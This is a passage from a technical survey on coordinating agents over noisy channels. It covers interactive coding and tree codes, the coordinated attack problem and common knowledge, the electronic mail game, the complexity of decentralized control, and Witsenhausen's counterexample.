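which is the theoretical limit for n uses per number. At P = 3N, six uses reduce the variance by a factor of 4,096, compared with 19 if agent 1 repeats the number six times without feedback.

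Schalkwijk and Kailath used this idea to send digital messages. Agent 1 represents its nR bits as one of 2^(nR) evenly spaced points. The spacing shrinks like 2^(−nR), while the standard deviation of agent 2's error shrinks like 2^(−nC). If R is below C, the number of standard deviations between neighbouring points grows exponentially with n. Since the tails of the normal distribution fall off very fast, the error probability falls as the exponential of an exponential. Sahai and Mitter extend the scheme to bits that arrive one after another, and conclude that anytime capacity equals ordinary capacity on this channel, however large α is.

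A binary symmetric channel doesn't allow this, even with perfect feedback. Any pattern of d flips has a probability of at least q^d (for q below ½), so the chance of an uncorrected mistake can fall no faster than that. At q = 0.05 and λ = 1.5, with one use per step, no scheme can keep the average of |s|^η bounded for η above about 7.4. The probability of a large deviation therefore falls only as a power law in its size. If agent 2's corrections have a maximum strength, a long enough run of flips will eventually push the vehicle beyond recovery. To rule that out, the agents would need a channel with a zero-error capacity of at least log₂ λ.

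Agent 1 can sometimes get feedback without a return channel, because it sees how the state changes and can often infer from this what agent 2 did and what it must have received. Sahai and Mitter extend their sufficiency results to agents without an explicit return channel. If a correction takes several steps to affect the state, this feedback is delayed by the same number of steps.

### Conversations that one error can derail

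So far, only agent 1 has had something to report. When both agents talk, each message may depend on what the sender has heard. *A Lower Bound on the Essential Interactive Capacity* (2019) gives the example of remote chess, where 12 bits are enough to announce a move. If a move is received incorrectly and nobody notices, the players' boards no longer match, and each later move responds to a position the other player doesn't have.

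The standard model of such a conversation is pointer jumping, which Ghaffari illustrates in lecture slides. The agents must find a path from the top of a binary tree to the bottom. At odd levels only agent 1 knows whether the path goes left or right, and at even levels only agent 2 does. Without noise, they take turns announcing the next branch. If noise flips agent 1's first bit, agent 2 continues in the wrong half of the tree, and every branch it then announces is irrelevant to the true path.

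Some exchanges are less fragile. In the rendezvous experiment by Mostaani and colleagues, each message depends only on the sender's current position, so an error misleads the partner for just one step, until the next message arrives.

Protecting each bit separately takes many channel uses. Suppose a conversation has 100 one-bit turns and should fail at most 1% of the time at q = 0.11. Each turn may fail with probability at most 1 in 10,000, which takes 15 repetitions and a majority vote. The whole conversation takes 1,500 channel uses, whereas a one-way message of 100 bits with the same 1% limit takes about 260. Longer conversations also need more repetitions per turn, with 25 for a conversation of 10,000 turns. A long block code would average out the noise, but an agent can't encode its future messages before it hears the replies.

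Separate protection is even weaker against adversarial errors, where a scheme must tolerate every pattern of errors up to a given share of the transmission. Flipping 8 of the 15 copies of a single bit, only about 0.5% of the 1,500 transmitted bits, makes the conversation fail. The share of flips needed goes to zero as the conversation gets longer.

### Schulman's tree codes

Schulman showed in the early 1990s that the length of a noisy conversation need only be a constant multiple of its noiseless length. His tool was the tree code, which lets later symbols protect earlier ones. An agent feeds its bits into the encoder one at a time, and the encoder immediately outputs one symbol from a fixed alphabet. That symbol depends on all the bits so far. If two input streams first differ at step a, then for every later step t their outputs must differ in at least

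δ(t − a + 1)

of the positions from a to t, where δ is a constant called the relative distance.

For example, suppose δ is ½ and two streams first differ at step 5. From step 5 through step 24, the encoder produces 20 symbols for each stream, and the two outputs differ in at least 10 of them. The receiver picks the stream whose output is closest to what it has received, so it can still be wrong about step 5 only if noise has corrupted at least 5 of those 20 symbols, and this minimum grows as more symbols arrive.

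At every step, each agent decodes its partner's entire stream again. If the new decoding shows that the agent has been following a wrong branch, it returns to the last point where the histories agree and continues from there. Each error therefore wastes only a limited number of turns.

Tree codes are closely related to anytime reliability. If errors are rare enough, the chance that random noise corrupts a fixed share of a long stretch falls exponentially with its length. Sahai and Mitter use randomly chosen tree codes to show that anytime communication is possible without feedback at every rate below capacity. Random choice is not enough against adversarial errors. *Explicit Binary Tree Codes with Polylogarithmic Size Alphabet* points out that a random tree code with a fixed alphabet almost certainly has a relative distance of zero. A large tree has so many branches that two of them will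 almost certainly produce the same symbols for a while, which an adversary could exploit.

Schulman proved that good tree codes exist, but did not show how to construct them efficiently. For about thirty years, every efficient construction with a proof had either a rate or a relative distance that shrank as the conversation grew. *The Rate-Immediacy Barrier in Explicit Tree Code Constructions* (Cohen, Schulman and Srivastava, 2026) explained part of the difficulty. Existing constructions satisfied immediacy, a stronger distance condition than necessary, which forces the rate towards zero.

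In November 2026, Dittmer and Ostrovsky solved the problem in *Explicit O(1) Tree Code* with a code that has a constant rate and a constant relative distance. The stream can be any length, and encoding t bits takes a number of operations proportional to t. The code avoids the barrier because it guarantees distance only from the first difference between two streams, whereas immediacy also requires it from every later difference.

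The encoder combines two parts. A local code, which a computer finds by brute-force search, protects short stretches. For longer stretches, the encoder groups the bits into packets and computes a check from all earlier packets. In its simplest form, the check at time t is the sum

Σ wⱼ/(t − j)

over earlier packets j, calculated modulo a prime. If two streams differ in k earlier packets, the difference between their checks is a sum with k nonzero terms. Over a common denominator, its numerator is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most k − 1, so the checks can agree at no more than k − 1 later times. This alone does not give a constant relative distance. Dittmer and Ostrovsky get there by also shifting each term within a longer vector, by an amount that depends on how recent the packet is.

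The constants are far from practical. The local part alone produces 49 output bits for each input bit, although Dittmer and Ostrovsky did not try to optimise this. Their theorem covers only encoding, but a working system also needs a fast decoder.

### How many errors a conversation can survive

Schulman's original scheme tolerates adversarial errors in up to 1/240 of the symbols. Braverman and Rao, in *Towards Coding for Maximum Errors in Interactive Communication*, raised this to any fraction below 1/4 with a larger but still fixed alphabet, and to any fraction below 1/8 when sending only bits.

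If the order of speaking is fixed in advance, the limit on the fraction of corrupted symbols the agents can tolerate is 1/4. One agent, say agent 1, sends at most half of the symbols. Suppose it has one of two possible observations. The adversary makes the first half of agent 1's symbols look as if it had the first observation, and the second half as if it had the second. Whichever is true, the adversary changes at most half of agent 1's symbols, or a quarter of the total. Agent 2 receives the same symbols in both cases, so it can't tell which observation agent 1 had.

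The limit depends on the rules:

- With bits instead of a larger alphabet, the best possible threshold is 1/6 for flips and 1/2 for erasures, as Gupta and Zhang, in *The Optimal Error Resilience of Interactive Communication Over Binary Channels*, proved. Gupta and Zhang (2022), in *Efficient Interactive Coding Achieving Optimal Error Resilience Over the Binary Channel*, then looked for schemes that are also fast to compute.
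- If the agents can decide who speaks next as they go along, *Optimal Error Rates for Interactive Coding I* (2013) gives a threshold of 2/7 and proves that it is optimal in that model. Efremenko, Kol and Saxena, in *Interactive Error Resilience Beyond 2/7*, return to the adaptive setting and go past that figure, so the exact rules for taking turns matter.
- If symbols can also disappear unnoticed or appear from nowhere, the agents may lose count of the turns. Sherstov and Wu, in *Optimal Interactive Coding for Insertions, Deletions, and Substitutions*, show that the threshold of 1/4 still holds.

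### How much longer the conversation gets

A scheme that tolerates many errors can be inefficient when errors are rare. *Capacity-Approaching Deterministic Interactive Coding Schemes Against Adversarial Errors* notes that the schemes of Schulman and of Braverman and Rao have a rate below ½ however few errors occur, so they at least double the length of the conversation.

Kol and Raz were the first to ask how close to 1 the rate can get. They found that on a binary symmetric channel with small q it is

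1 − Θ(√h(q)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. One-way messages lose only h(q). At q = 0.0001, h(q) is 0.15% and its square root is 3.8%, so rare errors hurt a conversation far more than a one-way message.

A simple scheme shows where the square root comes from. The agents exchange k bits, then compare short hashes of what they have heard. If the hashes differ, they repeat those k bits. If a check takes c bits, checking adds c/k per bit of conversation. Errors occur at rate q and each wastes about k bits, which adds qk. Checking less often shrinks the first term but increases the second, and their sum c/k + qk is smallest at k = √(c/q), where it equals 2√(cq). With q = 0.0001 and c = 1, the agents should check every 100 bits, for an overhead of about 2%.

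Haeupler (2014), in *Interactive Channel Capacity Revisited*, reached a rate of 1 − O(√q) for random errors and for adversarial errors fixed in advance. Against an adversary that can react to the conversation, the loss is slightly larger, of order √(q log log(1/q)). For small q, h(q) is roughly q log₂(1/q), so both rates exceed the upper limit of Kol and Raz. The results are consistent because they rest on different assumptions about who speaks when. Kol and Raz allow conversations with an irregular order of turns but require the noisy version to follow a timetable fixed in advance. Haeupler's schemes need either a regular order, such as strict alternation, or a timetable that can adapt to errors. Haeupler conjectures that these rates are optimal up to the constant in the loss term.

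Early schemes with such high rates relied on random hashes. *Explicit Capacity Approaching Coding for Interactive Communication* (Gelles, Haeupler and colleagues, 2017) gives an efficient scheme that uses no randomness and achieves the rate of Kol and Raz on the binary symmetric channel.

Agents can avoid most of the loss by taking longer turns. *Bridging the Capacity Gap Between Interactive and One-Way Communication* (Haeupler and Velingker, 2016) shows that once the average message is longer than some fixed power of 1/q, the rate returns to 1 − Θ(h(q)), as for one-way messages. This holds for adversarial errors fixed in advance. If the agents share random bits, the scheme also adjusts to the actual error rate, which need not be known beforehand.

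For noisier channels, no exact formula is known for the interactive capacity at a given error rate. *Improved bounds on the interactive capacity via error pattern analysis* (2024) reports that on binary channels with symmetric noise, including bit flips and erasures, interactive capacity is within a constant factor of ordinary capacity.

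## Why unreliable messages cannot create common knowledge

Coding can make errors in a long conversation as rare as the agents like. But if any message can get lost, no code makes an agent certain that its last message arrived, and some joint actions seem to require that certainty.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, define the levels of shared knowledge involved. An agent knows a fact F if F holds in every situation consistent with what the agent has observed. For two agents,

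- E F means that both know F
- E²F means that both know that both know F
- EᵏF repeats "both know that" k times
- C F, common knowledge, means that EᵏF holds for every k.

The higher levels can affect what agents are able to do. Suppose two children both have mud on their foreheads, and each sees only the other's. Both know that at least one of them is muddy, but neither knows that the other knows it. If their father keeps asking whether they can prove their own foreheads are muddy, they will always answer no. Suppose instead that he first announces that at least one of them is muddy. They still answer no the first time, but each then realises that the other must have seen mud, and both answer yes the second time. Both children already knew what he announced, but it became common knowledge because each heard it and saw the other hear it. The children need only E² to answer yes, but other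 tasks need every level at once.

### The coordinated attack problem

Two army divisions are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. They have no prior plan to attack, and neither general will attack without being sure the other will too. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, trace this puzzle to the 1970s and describe it as the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

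General A proposes an attack at dawn, and the messenger gets through. Both generals now know of the proposal, but A doesn't know that B knows. B sends an acknowledgement, which also gets through. Now A knows that B knows, but B can't tell whether the acknowledgement arrived. Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge, but the sender of the latest message never knows whether it arrived.

Halpern and Moses prove by induction on the number of delivered messages that no protocol can guarantee a joint attack:

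1. If no message arrives, B has not heard of the plan, so there is no joint attack.
2. Assume that k delivered messages are never enough, and suppose that k + 1 are.
3. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so the sender would also attack if it had been lost.
4. Neither general ever attacks alone, so the intended receiver must also attack in that case.
5. The generals therefore attack after only k delivered messages, which contradicts the assumption.

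(If the loss leads the receiver to send something else, that message can get lost too.)

The same argument can be made in terms of knowledge. If a protocol never lets one general attack alone, a general who attacks knows that the other is attacking, knows that the other knows this, and so on. An attack therefore requires common knowledge that it is happening. But Halpern and Moses show that when communication isn't guaranteed, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would also have become so without any messages. Since the generals don't attack without messages, they can never attack under such a protocol.

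### Which assumptions the proof needs

The proof assumes that any message can get lost, that silence means no attack, and that neither general may ever attack alone. The generals can avoid the result by dropping any one of these assumptions.

| Assumption | How the agents can drop it | What they can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Any message can get lost | Use a link that always delivers after a known delay | Act together for certain after one message |
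| Silence means no joint action | Agree on a time beforehand | Act together for certain, but without responding to news |
| Nobody may ever act alone | Accept a small risk | Act together almost always |

In the rendezvous scheme in the second row, both agents enter the goal on the sixth step. They can do this with certainty because a shared clock makes the time common knowledge without any messages.

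Dropping the requirement that both generals attack at the same moment doesn't help. Halpern and Moses prove that no protocol can guarantee even that if one general attacks, the other eventually will. Random choices don't produce certainty either, but they can reduce the danger for agents who accept some risk.

Limits on which messages can get lost help in some cases. *Back to the Coordinated Attack Problem* (2021) lists several possible limits, including that the enemy can capture only one general's messengers, or at most one messenger a day. If B knows that its own messengers always get through, B can decide and announce the decision. If the enemy can capture at most one messenger a day, the generals still cannot be certain to agree within any fixed number of days. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum show that after R rounds of exchange, the chance of disagreement is at least a constant times 3^(−R).

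Even guaranteed delivery doesn't create common knowledge if the delay is uncertain. Suppose a message takes either no time or exactly one second, and the generals have no common clock. A has to wait one second to be sure that B has the message. B, who doesn't know when A sent it, has to wait a second after receiving it to be sure that A is sure. A then has to allow for B's wait, and so on. Every further round of "A knows that B knows" takes another second, so the generals never reach common knowledge. A time stamp solves the problem if the generals share a clock, because one second after the stated time both know that the message has arrived. They can also act when they send or receive the message, if being up to a second apart does no harm.

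### Three copies or three acknowledgements

Suppose that general A sends three messengers with the same message and attacks at dawn whether or not any of them arrive. Each gets lost independently with probability 0.1, and general B attacks if at least one arrives. A attacks alone only if all three get lost, which has probability 0.1³ = 0.001. The generals therefore attack together with probability 99.9%, although the impossibility result rules out certainty.

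The generals could instead use the three journeys for a proposal, an acknowledgement and an acknowledgement of the acknowledgement. Suppose the general who sends the last message attacks if the first two arrived, and the other general attacks only if the last one arrives. If only the last message is lost, its sender attacks alone.

| Messages sent | Copies: one attacks alone | Copies: both attack | Acknowledgements: one attacks alone | Acknowledgements: both attack |
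|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 1% | 99% | 9% | 81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 8.1% | 72.9% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99.999% | 6.6% | 59.0% |

Acknowledgements slightly lower the risk that one general attacks alone, but only because they often prevent any attack. However long the chain of acknowledgements, a general who attacks after sending the last message has a 10% chance of attacking alone.

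Combining repetition with acknowledgement doesn't help much. If A sends three copies and attacks only after receiving at least one of three copies of B's acknowledgement, the risk of a lone attack is still about one in a thousand, though now B is the one who might attack alone. If A instead sent six copies without requiring an acknowledgement, the risk would fall to one in a million. Requiring an acknowledgement therefore makes sense mainly if it is much worse for A to attack alone than for B.

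Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, calculate when attacking is worth the risk. In their version, A learns whether the enemy is prepared, which has probability δ, and B can find out only from A. Both generals staying back scores 0, a successful joint attack scores 1, and any failed attack scores −M. Let ℓ be the probability that B doesn't get the message. If ℓ is small enough, the best rule is for A to attack whenever the enemy is unprepared and for B to attack whenever it has heard from A. The average score is

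(1 − δ) [1 − (M + 1)ℓ].

If A waits for a confirmation that can get lost with the same probability, the whole expression is multiplied by 1 − ℓ, so waiting makes a worthwhile attack less valuable. With M = 10 and messengers who get lost 10% of the time, the term in square brackets is −0.1 for one messenger, 0.89 for two and 0.989 for three, so the attack is worthwhile only if at least two messengers are sent.

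### When losses are not random

Sending copies works so well because the losses are independent. An enemy that chooses which messengers to capture could stop all three. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum study this case for R rounds, with both agents sending a message in each round. Each agent privately observes whether it is ready. The agents may attack only if both are ready, and they must attack if both are ready and every message arrives. The enemy chooses the losses without seeing the agents' random choices.

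The best strategy comes from Varghese and Lynch. Agent 1 picks a random key between 1 and R and includes it in its messages. Both agents start at level 0, and an agent that hears from a partner at level j moves up to level j + 1 if it is below that level. At the end, an agent attacks if it knows the key, knows that both are ready, and is at a level at least as high as the key. The two levels never differ by more than one, so the agents can disagree only if the key equals the higher level, which has a probability of at most 1/R. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum show that the levels measure nested knowledge exactly, in that an agent at level n knows that Eⁿ⁻¹ holds for the facts about who is ready, but doesn't know that Eⁿ does.

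They also prove that no strategy can do better. Let ε be the largest chance of disagreement that a strategy allows. For any pattern of losses, the agents' probabilities of attacking can differ by at most ε. If both are ready and every message arrives, both attack for certain. Suppose agent 2 misses its last message. Agent 1 doesn't notice and still attacks for certain, so agent 2 attacks with probability at least 1 − ε. Agent 2 wouldn't notice if agent 1 had missed its last two messages, so in that case agent 1 attacks with probability at least 1 − 2ε. Each step removes one more round of messages and lowers the bound by ε. After R steps, one agent has received nothing and still attacks with probability at least 1 − Rε. But that agent can't rule out that its partner isn't ready, so its probability of attacking must be zero, and ε is therefore at least 1/R.

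Against such an enemy, reducing the risk to 0.001 takes 1,000 rounds instead of three copies. Morris and Shin note that computer scientists usually want guaranteed minimum performance rather than the best average, which is one reason computer scientists still care about the stricter notions of shared knowledge.

### The electronic mail game

The paradox is stronger if each general looks after their own interests. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that players may then behave very differently from players with common knowledge, even after many confirmations. In Morris and Shin's retelling with generals, A and B receive these payoffs if the enemy is unprepared:

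| | B attacks | B stays back |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks | 1, 1 | −M, 0 |
| A stays back | 0, −M | 0, 0 |

If the enemy is prepared, attacking yields −M whatever the other general does. When A learns that the enemy is unprepared, it sends a message. Each general confirms every message it receives, including confirmations, until a message is lost.

Take M = 10, a 20% chance that the enemy is prepared, and a 1% chance of losing each message.

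- If B hears nothing, the enemy is prepared with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01), or 96%. B stays back.
- If A has sent its message but gets no confirmation, either the message got lost, with probability 0.01, or the confirmation did, with probability 0.99 × 0.01. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.3%, and in that case B stays back. Attacking would give A at most about −4.5 on average, so A stays back too.
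- If B has received one message but no reply to its confirmation, it is again slightly more likely than not that A never got the confirmation and is staying back. So B also stays back.

The same argument applies to any number of confirmations, so the generals never attack. *Faulty Communication*, a study of variations on the game, reports that the result still holds with more realistic message timing and with more than two players.

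Many people find this conclusion implausible. In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) cites several experiments with similar games in which many participants chose the joint action after a few messages. He argues that this behaviour is reasonable and that the error in the models is the assumption that rationality is common knowledge. In his model of the attack, a general is rational if it attacks only when it believes that the other will. If the generals believe in each other's rationality only up to some finite level, however high, they can attack without common belief that they will attack.

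### Why a team can still coordinate

A cooperative team doesn't need Lederman's solution. Morris and Shin point out that the unravelling argument only works if the generals can't commit to a plan in advance and have different objectives. Their objectives differ because a general who stays back loses nothing if the other attacks alone. If the generals could commit, they could agree that A attacks whenever the enemy is unprepared and B attacks after one message. With the numbers above, A's average payoff is then 0.8 × (0.99 − 0.01 × 10), or 0.71. B never attacks alone, so its average is 0.8 × 0.99, or 0.79. Perfect communication would give each of them 0.8, and never attacking gives 0.

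A common reward also prevents the unravelling. Both generals now get −10 if either attacks alone, so staying back is risky too. Attacking is the better choice if the other general attacks with probability above M/(2M + 1), or 47.6%. Without a confirmation, A still sees a 49.7% chance that B has the message, so if B follows the plan, A should too. In general, A should follow it whenever ℓ is below 1/(M + 1), the same condition under which the plan beats never attacking.

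Even with a common reward, the agents may not find this plan. If each expects the other to stay back, neither can improve the reward by attacking alone. They need to choose their policies together before sending any messages.

### Common p-belief

Self-interested generals can also coordinate if they use a better protocol. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) explains why by introducing a graded version of common knowledge. A fact is common p-belief if both agents believe it with probability at least p, both believe with probability at least p that both believe it to that degree, and so on through every level.

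With the individual payoffs, attacking is worthwhile for a general who believes with probability at least M/(M + 1), or 91% when M = 10, that the other will attack. If it is common 0.91-belief that the enemy is unprepared, both generals can attack and neither has a reason to deviate.

Suppose A sends one message and B sends no confirmation. If the message arrives, B is certain that the enemy is unprepared, and A is 99% sure that B knows. Each further level of belief also has a probability of at least 99%, so the fact is common 0.99-belief and the generals attack. With endless confirmations, the fact never becomes common p-belief for any p of one half or more, however many messages arrive. Confirmations do harm because a general who expects a reply and doesn't get it is only about 50% confident that his message arrived, while one who expects no reply remains 99% confident.

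Monderer and Samet's results also apply to other games with finitely many actions. If each player strictly prefers to follow a plan when the payoffs are common knowledge, each still does when the payoffs are only common p-belief, for some p below 1.

With a continuous range of actions, common p-belief may not be enough for self-interested players. In Morris and Shin's example, two people want to meet somewhere along a street, preferably at one end if it is dry and at the other if it is wet. One sees the weather and the other has a forecast that is wrong with probability ε. Each wants the other to go to the better end, but benefits from going there itself only if that brings it closer to the other. The two therefore keep adjusting towards each other's average position, and the only stable outcome is for both to ignore the weather. Their combined payoff then averages zero. If they agree that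 each will go to the end its own information indicates, the payoff averages 1 − 3ε, so a team with a common reward should use the forecast as long as ε is below a third.

### Redundancy and safe defaults

A team that chooses its policy in advance must decide how many copies of a message to send. Suppose success scores 1, acting alone scores −M, and each copy is lost independently with probability 0.1. With n copies, the risk of losing them all reduces the average score for a joint action by (M + 1) × 0.1ⁿ. If M is 10,000, four copies are not quite enough to make the action worthwhile, five preserve 90% of its value and six preserve 99%. Very large penalties therefore require only a few more copies, provided that the losses are independent. If one burst of interference can destroy all the copies, the sender should spread them out over time or use different links.

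Acknowledgements still save transmissions, because the sender can stop repeating a message once it receives an acknowledgement. If none comes, the sender should keep sending copies while there is time and then follow the agreed plan. If it acted only after receiving an acknowledgement, the other agent would be the one in doubt, since it couldn't be sure the acknowledgement had arrived.

The agents also need to agree on what to do if they hear nothing. The best default is an action that does little damage whatever the partner does. An aircraft that needs clearance to use a shared runway can hold its position until the clearance arrives, so a lost message delays the aircraft but doesn't cause a collision.

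## Why the best joint policy is hard to find

Choosing a joint policy in advance only helps if the designer can find a good one. The channel's capacity limits what any pair of agents can do, but a designer can't work out from the capacity which pair of policies comes closest to that limit. For Dec-POMDPs in general, no fast algorithm can find the best pair, even if the designer knows every probability exactly.

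### Guessing what the other agent has seen

A single agent with imperfect observations can summarise them in a belief, the probability of each state. If two histories lead to the same belief, the same action is best after both. The agent can therefore work backwards from the last step and pick the best action for each belief separately, a method called dynamic programming.

To choose an action, each agent needs to predict what the other will do as well as estimate the state. Suppose agent 1 in the rendezvous is next to the goal and thinks agent 2 is too. Whether agent 1 should enter depends on whether agent 2 will enter now, which depends on the messages agent 2 has received, some of which noise may have altered. Agent 1 therefore has to consider every history agent 2 might have and what agent 2's policy does after each one. But agent 2's best policy also depends on agent 1's. Mahajan and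 Mannan (2013) explain in *Decentralized stochastic control* that each agent's expected future reward depends on the team's past and future policies, so the designer has to compare whole policies instead of optimising one action at a time.

Even short tasks have a great many joint policies. If each agent observes one bit per step and has two possible actions, then over three steps each agent has 14 possible histories and the pair has about 270 million joint policies. Over five steps, each agent has 62 histories and the pair has about 2 × 10³⁷ joint policies. A link between the agents makes the search larger still. If each agent also receives one bit per step from its partner, it has 1,364 possible histories over five steps.

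### A tiling puzzle for two agents

The finite-horizon problem is to decide whether any joint policy earns at least a given reward within a given number of steps. Bernstein and colleagues prove that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, which means it is among the hardest yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve it in every case, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. For a single agent with imperfect observations, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so a polynomial amount of memory is enough to solve it. If the single agent sees the state, polynomial time is enough.

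The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle is to fill a square grid with tiles of various types, given rules about which types may be neighbours and a fixed type for one corner. In the task, the environment picks two cells at random and reveals one to each agent, one bit at a time. Each agent then names a tile type for its own cell. They score −1 if their answers break a rule or give the same cell two different types, and 0 otherwise. Any two cells may be picked, so the agents can be sure of scoring 0 only if both policies describe the same complete and valid tiling.

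For a grid with 1,024 cells on each side, revealing the two cells takes only 40 steps. The task's description is also short, because its state records how the two cells are related, not where they are. Yet each policy has to cover more than a million cells. The task would be easy if the agents could tell each other their cells, because they would only need two tiles that fit those cells.

### What free messages change

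Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, classify team decision problems by what the agents observe and the penalty for sending messages. They assume that every message arrives instantly and correctly. If there is also no penalty, the agents should share all their observations, because they can still derive any less informative message from these and act on that. The problem is then no harder than for a single agent.

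| Messages | Each agent sees the state | Observations together determine the state | Part of the state stays hidden | No observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or with a penalty | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| Free and perfect | P | P | PSPACE | NP |

(The entries are complexity classes. P means polynomial time, and NP means that a computer can check a solution in polynomial time.)

Allowing messages at a penalty doesn't make the worst case easier, because a high enough penalty is equivalent to having no messages. Noisy links belong in the top row for a similar reason, since a binary symmetric channel with q = 0.5 conveys no information. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* likewise finds that adding communication doesn't change the worst-case complexity of any class it considers, although some of those classes can be solved in polynomial time.

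Even a single decision about whether to send a message can take a lot of computation. Suppose one agent discovers that the team has reached its goal. STEAM, a system for coordinating teams, has the agent announce this if the probability that the others don't know, multiplied by the penalty for their carrying on, exceeds the penalty for sending the message. Pynadath and Tambe derive the exact condition for sending it, which requires summing over all possible sequences of states and observations. With ten states, ten joint observations and ten steps, there can be 10²⁰ such sequences.

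### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Worst-case results don't show that small, natural tasks are hard. Witsenhausen's problem from 1968, in which one agent shifts a number to help the other estimate it, is stronger evidence. Each agent acts only once, yet nobody knows the exact optimum for the standard version. In the notation of Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, agent 1 sees x₀, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and shifts it by u₁ to x₁ = x₀ + u₁. Agent 2 sees y = x₁ + z, where z is normal noise with variance 1, and chooses an estimate u₂. The agents want to minimise

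J = k² E[u₁²] + E[(x₁ − u₂)²],

where E denotes the average and k determines how expensive shifting is. The dynamics are linear, the costs quadratic and the noise Gaussian. A single controller that remembers everything should use a linear rule in such problems, and Witsenhausen showed that this is not true for two agents with different information.

The shift also acts as a signal because agent 2 observes x₁ through a noisy channel. If agent 2 also knew x₀, it could work out x₁ from agent 1's rule, and the agents could reduce the total cost to zero without any shift.

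Most numerical work uses k = 0.2 and σ = 5. If agent 1 multiplies x₀ by a factor α and agent 2 makes the best estimate, the cost is

k²σ²(1 − α)² + α²σ²/(1 + α²σ²).

Two rules tie for the minimum total of 0.96. One multiplies the number by about 0.96, and nearly all of its total comes from agent 2's estimation error. The other multiplies the number by about 0.04, and nearly all of its total comes from shifting the number.

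Witsenhausen's two-point rule moves every number to +a or −a. *Low-Power Optimal Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample* (2025) writes it as u₁ = a·sign(x₀) − x₀. With a = 5, as in the earlier example, the total cost is about 0.40. Moving the points to ±4 lowers the total to about 0.365, because the shifts get smaller and agent 2 can still tell the points apart.

Using more than two points reduces the shifts further, but makes neighbouring points easier to confuse. In *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2012), Kron, Gattami and colleagues reached a cost of 0.16692462, then the lowest known. *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2014) reported a small further improvement. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) calls this the most studied version of the problem, and reports that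 seven steps gave the lowest cost when earlier work compared rules with different numbers of steps. The best known cost is still about 0.167.

Searching for good policies by alternately improving each agent's rule while keeping the other's fixed can get stuck at a cost of 0.96 in this problem. If agent 1 multiplies x₀ by 0.96, then x₁ is normally distributed and agent 2's best estimate is linear. Given that estimate, agent 1's best reply is again to multiply by 0.96. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, call such a pair person-by-person optimal, meaning that neither agent can do better by changing only its own rule. The best known pair of rules has less than a fifth of this cost.

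Lu and Li determine exactly when linear rules are optimal. If σ is at most ½, they are optimal for every k. For larger σ, they are optimal if and only if

k ≥ (2 − ρ)√(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the solution between 0 and 1 of σ²ρ(2 − ρ)(1 + ρ)² = 1. At σ = 5 the threshold is about 1.98, ten times the value of k in the standard version.

Below the threshold, agent 1's optimal rule is irregular. Lu and Li prove that the ratio x₁/x₀ has no limit as x₀ grows. The optimal rule therefore cannot be a "tame" function, a broad class that includes every function made of finitely many polynomial pieces, so no staircase with finitely many steps can be exactly optimal. Such a staircase may still be very nearly optimal. *Deterministic Annealing Optimization for Witsenhausen's and Related Decentralized Stochastic Control Problems* (2016) notes that piecewise linear rules can get arbitrarily close to the minimum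 cost.

The problem is still hard when a finite grid replaces the continuous numbers, since *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (2010) reports that discrete versions are NP-complete. Approximating the optimum is easier. Lu and Li report that Grover, Park and Sahai found strategies whose cost is within a constant factor of the optimum for all k and σ, whereas Mitter and Sahai showed that the best linear rule can be worse than a staircase rule by an arbitrarily large factor.

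### Who knows what, and when

Control theorists explain the difference between easy and hard team problems by their information structure, which specifies what each agent knows at each time. There are three main types:

- **Classical:** whoever acts later knows everything that those who acted earlier knew.
- **Quasi-classical:** if one agent's action can affect what another observes, the other knows what the first knew when it acted.
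- **Non-classical:** some action affects what another agent observes, but that agent does not know everything the first one knew.

Witsenhausen's problem is non-classical because agent 1's shift changes what agent 2 sees, but agent 2 doesn't know x₀. As Lu and Li recount, Ho and Chu proved that linear rules are optimal for quasi-classical teams with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. Agents in such teams have no reason to signal through their actions, because any agent who could read the signal already has the information.

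A noisy link usually makes the information structure non-classical. If each agent in the rendezvous always sent its position and the link delivered it without error one step later, the structure would be quasi-classical, because each agent would know what its partner knew when the partner sent the message. If the link can flip bits, the message still affects what the partner observes but no longer fully reveals the sender's position. The same is true if the link is error-free but carries too few bits to encode the position.

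### A fictitious coordinator

If agents have some information in common, they can use it to simplify the search. In the common-information approach of Nayyar and colleagues, the designer imagines a coordinator who sees only what both agents know. The coordinator gives each agent a prescription, which is a rule that maps the agent's private information to an action. Both agents know everything the coordinator would know, so they can work out the prescriptions themselves without a real coordinator.

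Nayyar and colleagues illustrate the reduction in search with two agents who share one bit, have one private bit each and choose between two actions. A full policy sets an action for each of the four combinations of bits an agent might see, so each agent has 16 policies and there are 256 pairs to compare. The coordinator already knows the shared bit, so it compares only 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of prescriptions for each of that bit's two values, or 32 in total.

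In longer tasks, the coordinator keeps a belief about the state and both agents' private information. Its problem is then an ordinary single-agent problem with imperfect observations, so dynamic programming works again. But each of the coordinator's actions is now a pair of prescriptions, one per agent, and each prescription assigns an action to every possible value of that agent's private information. If an agent has ten private bits and two possible actions, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ prescriptions for that agent alone.

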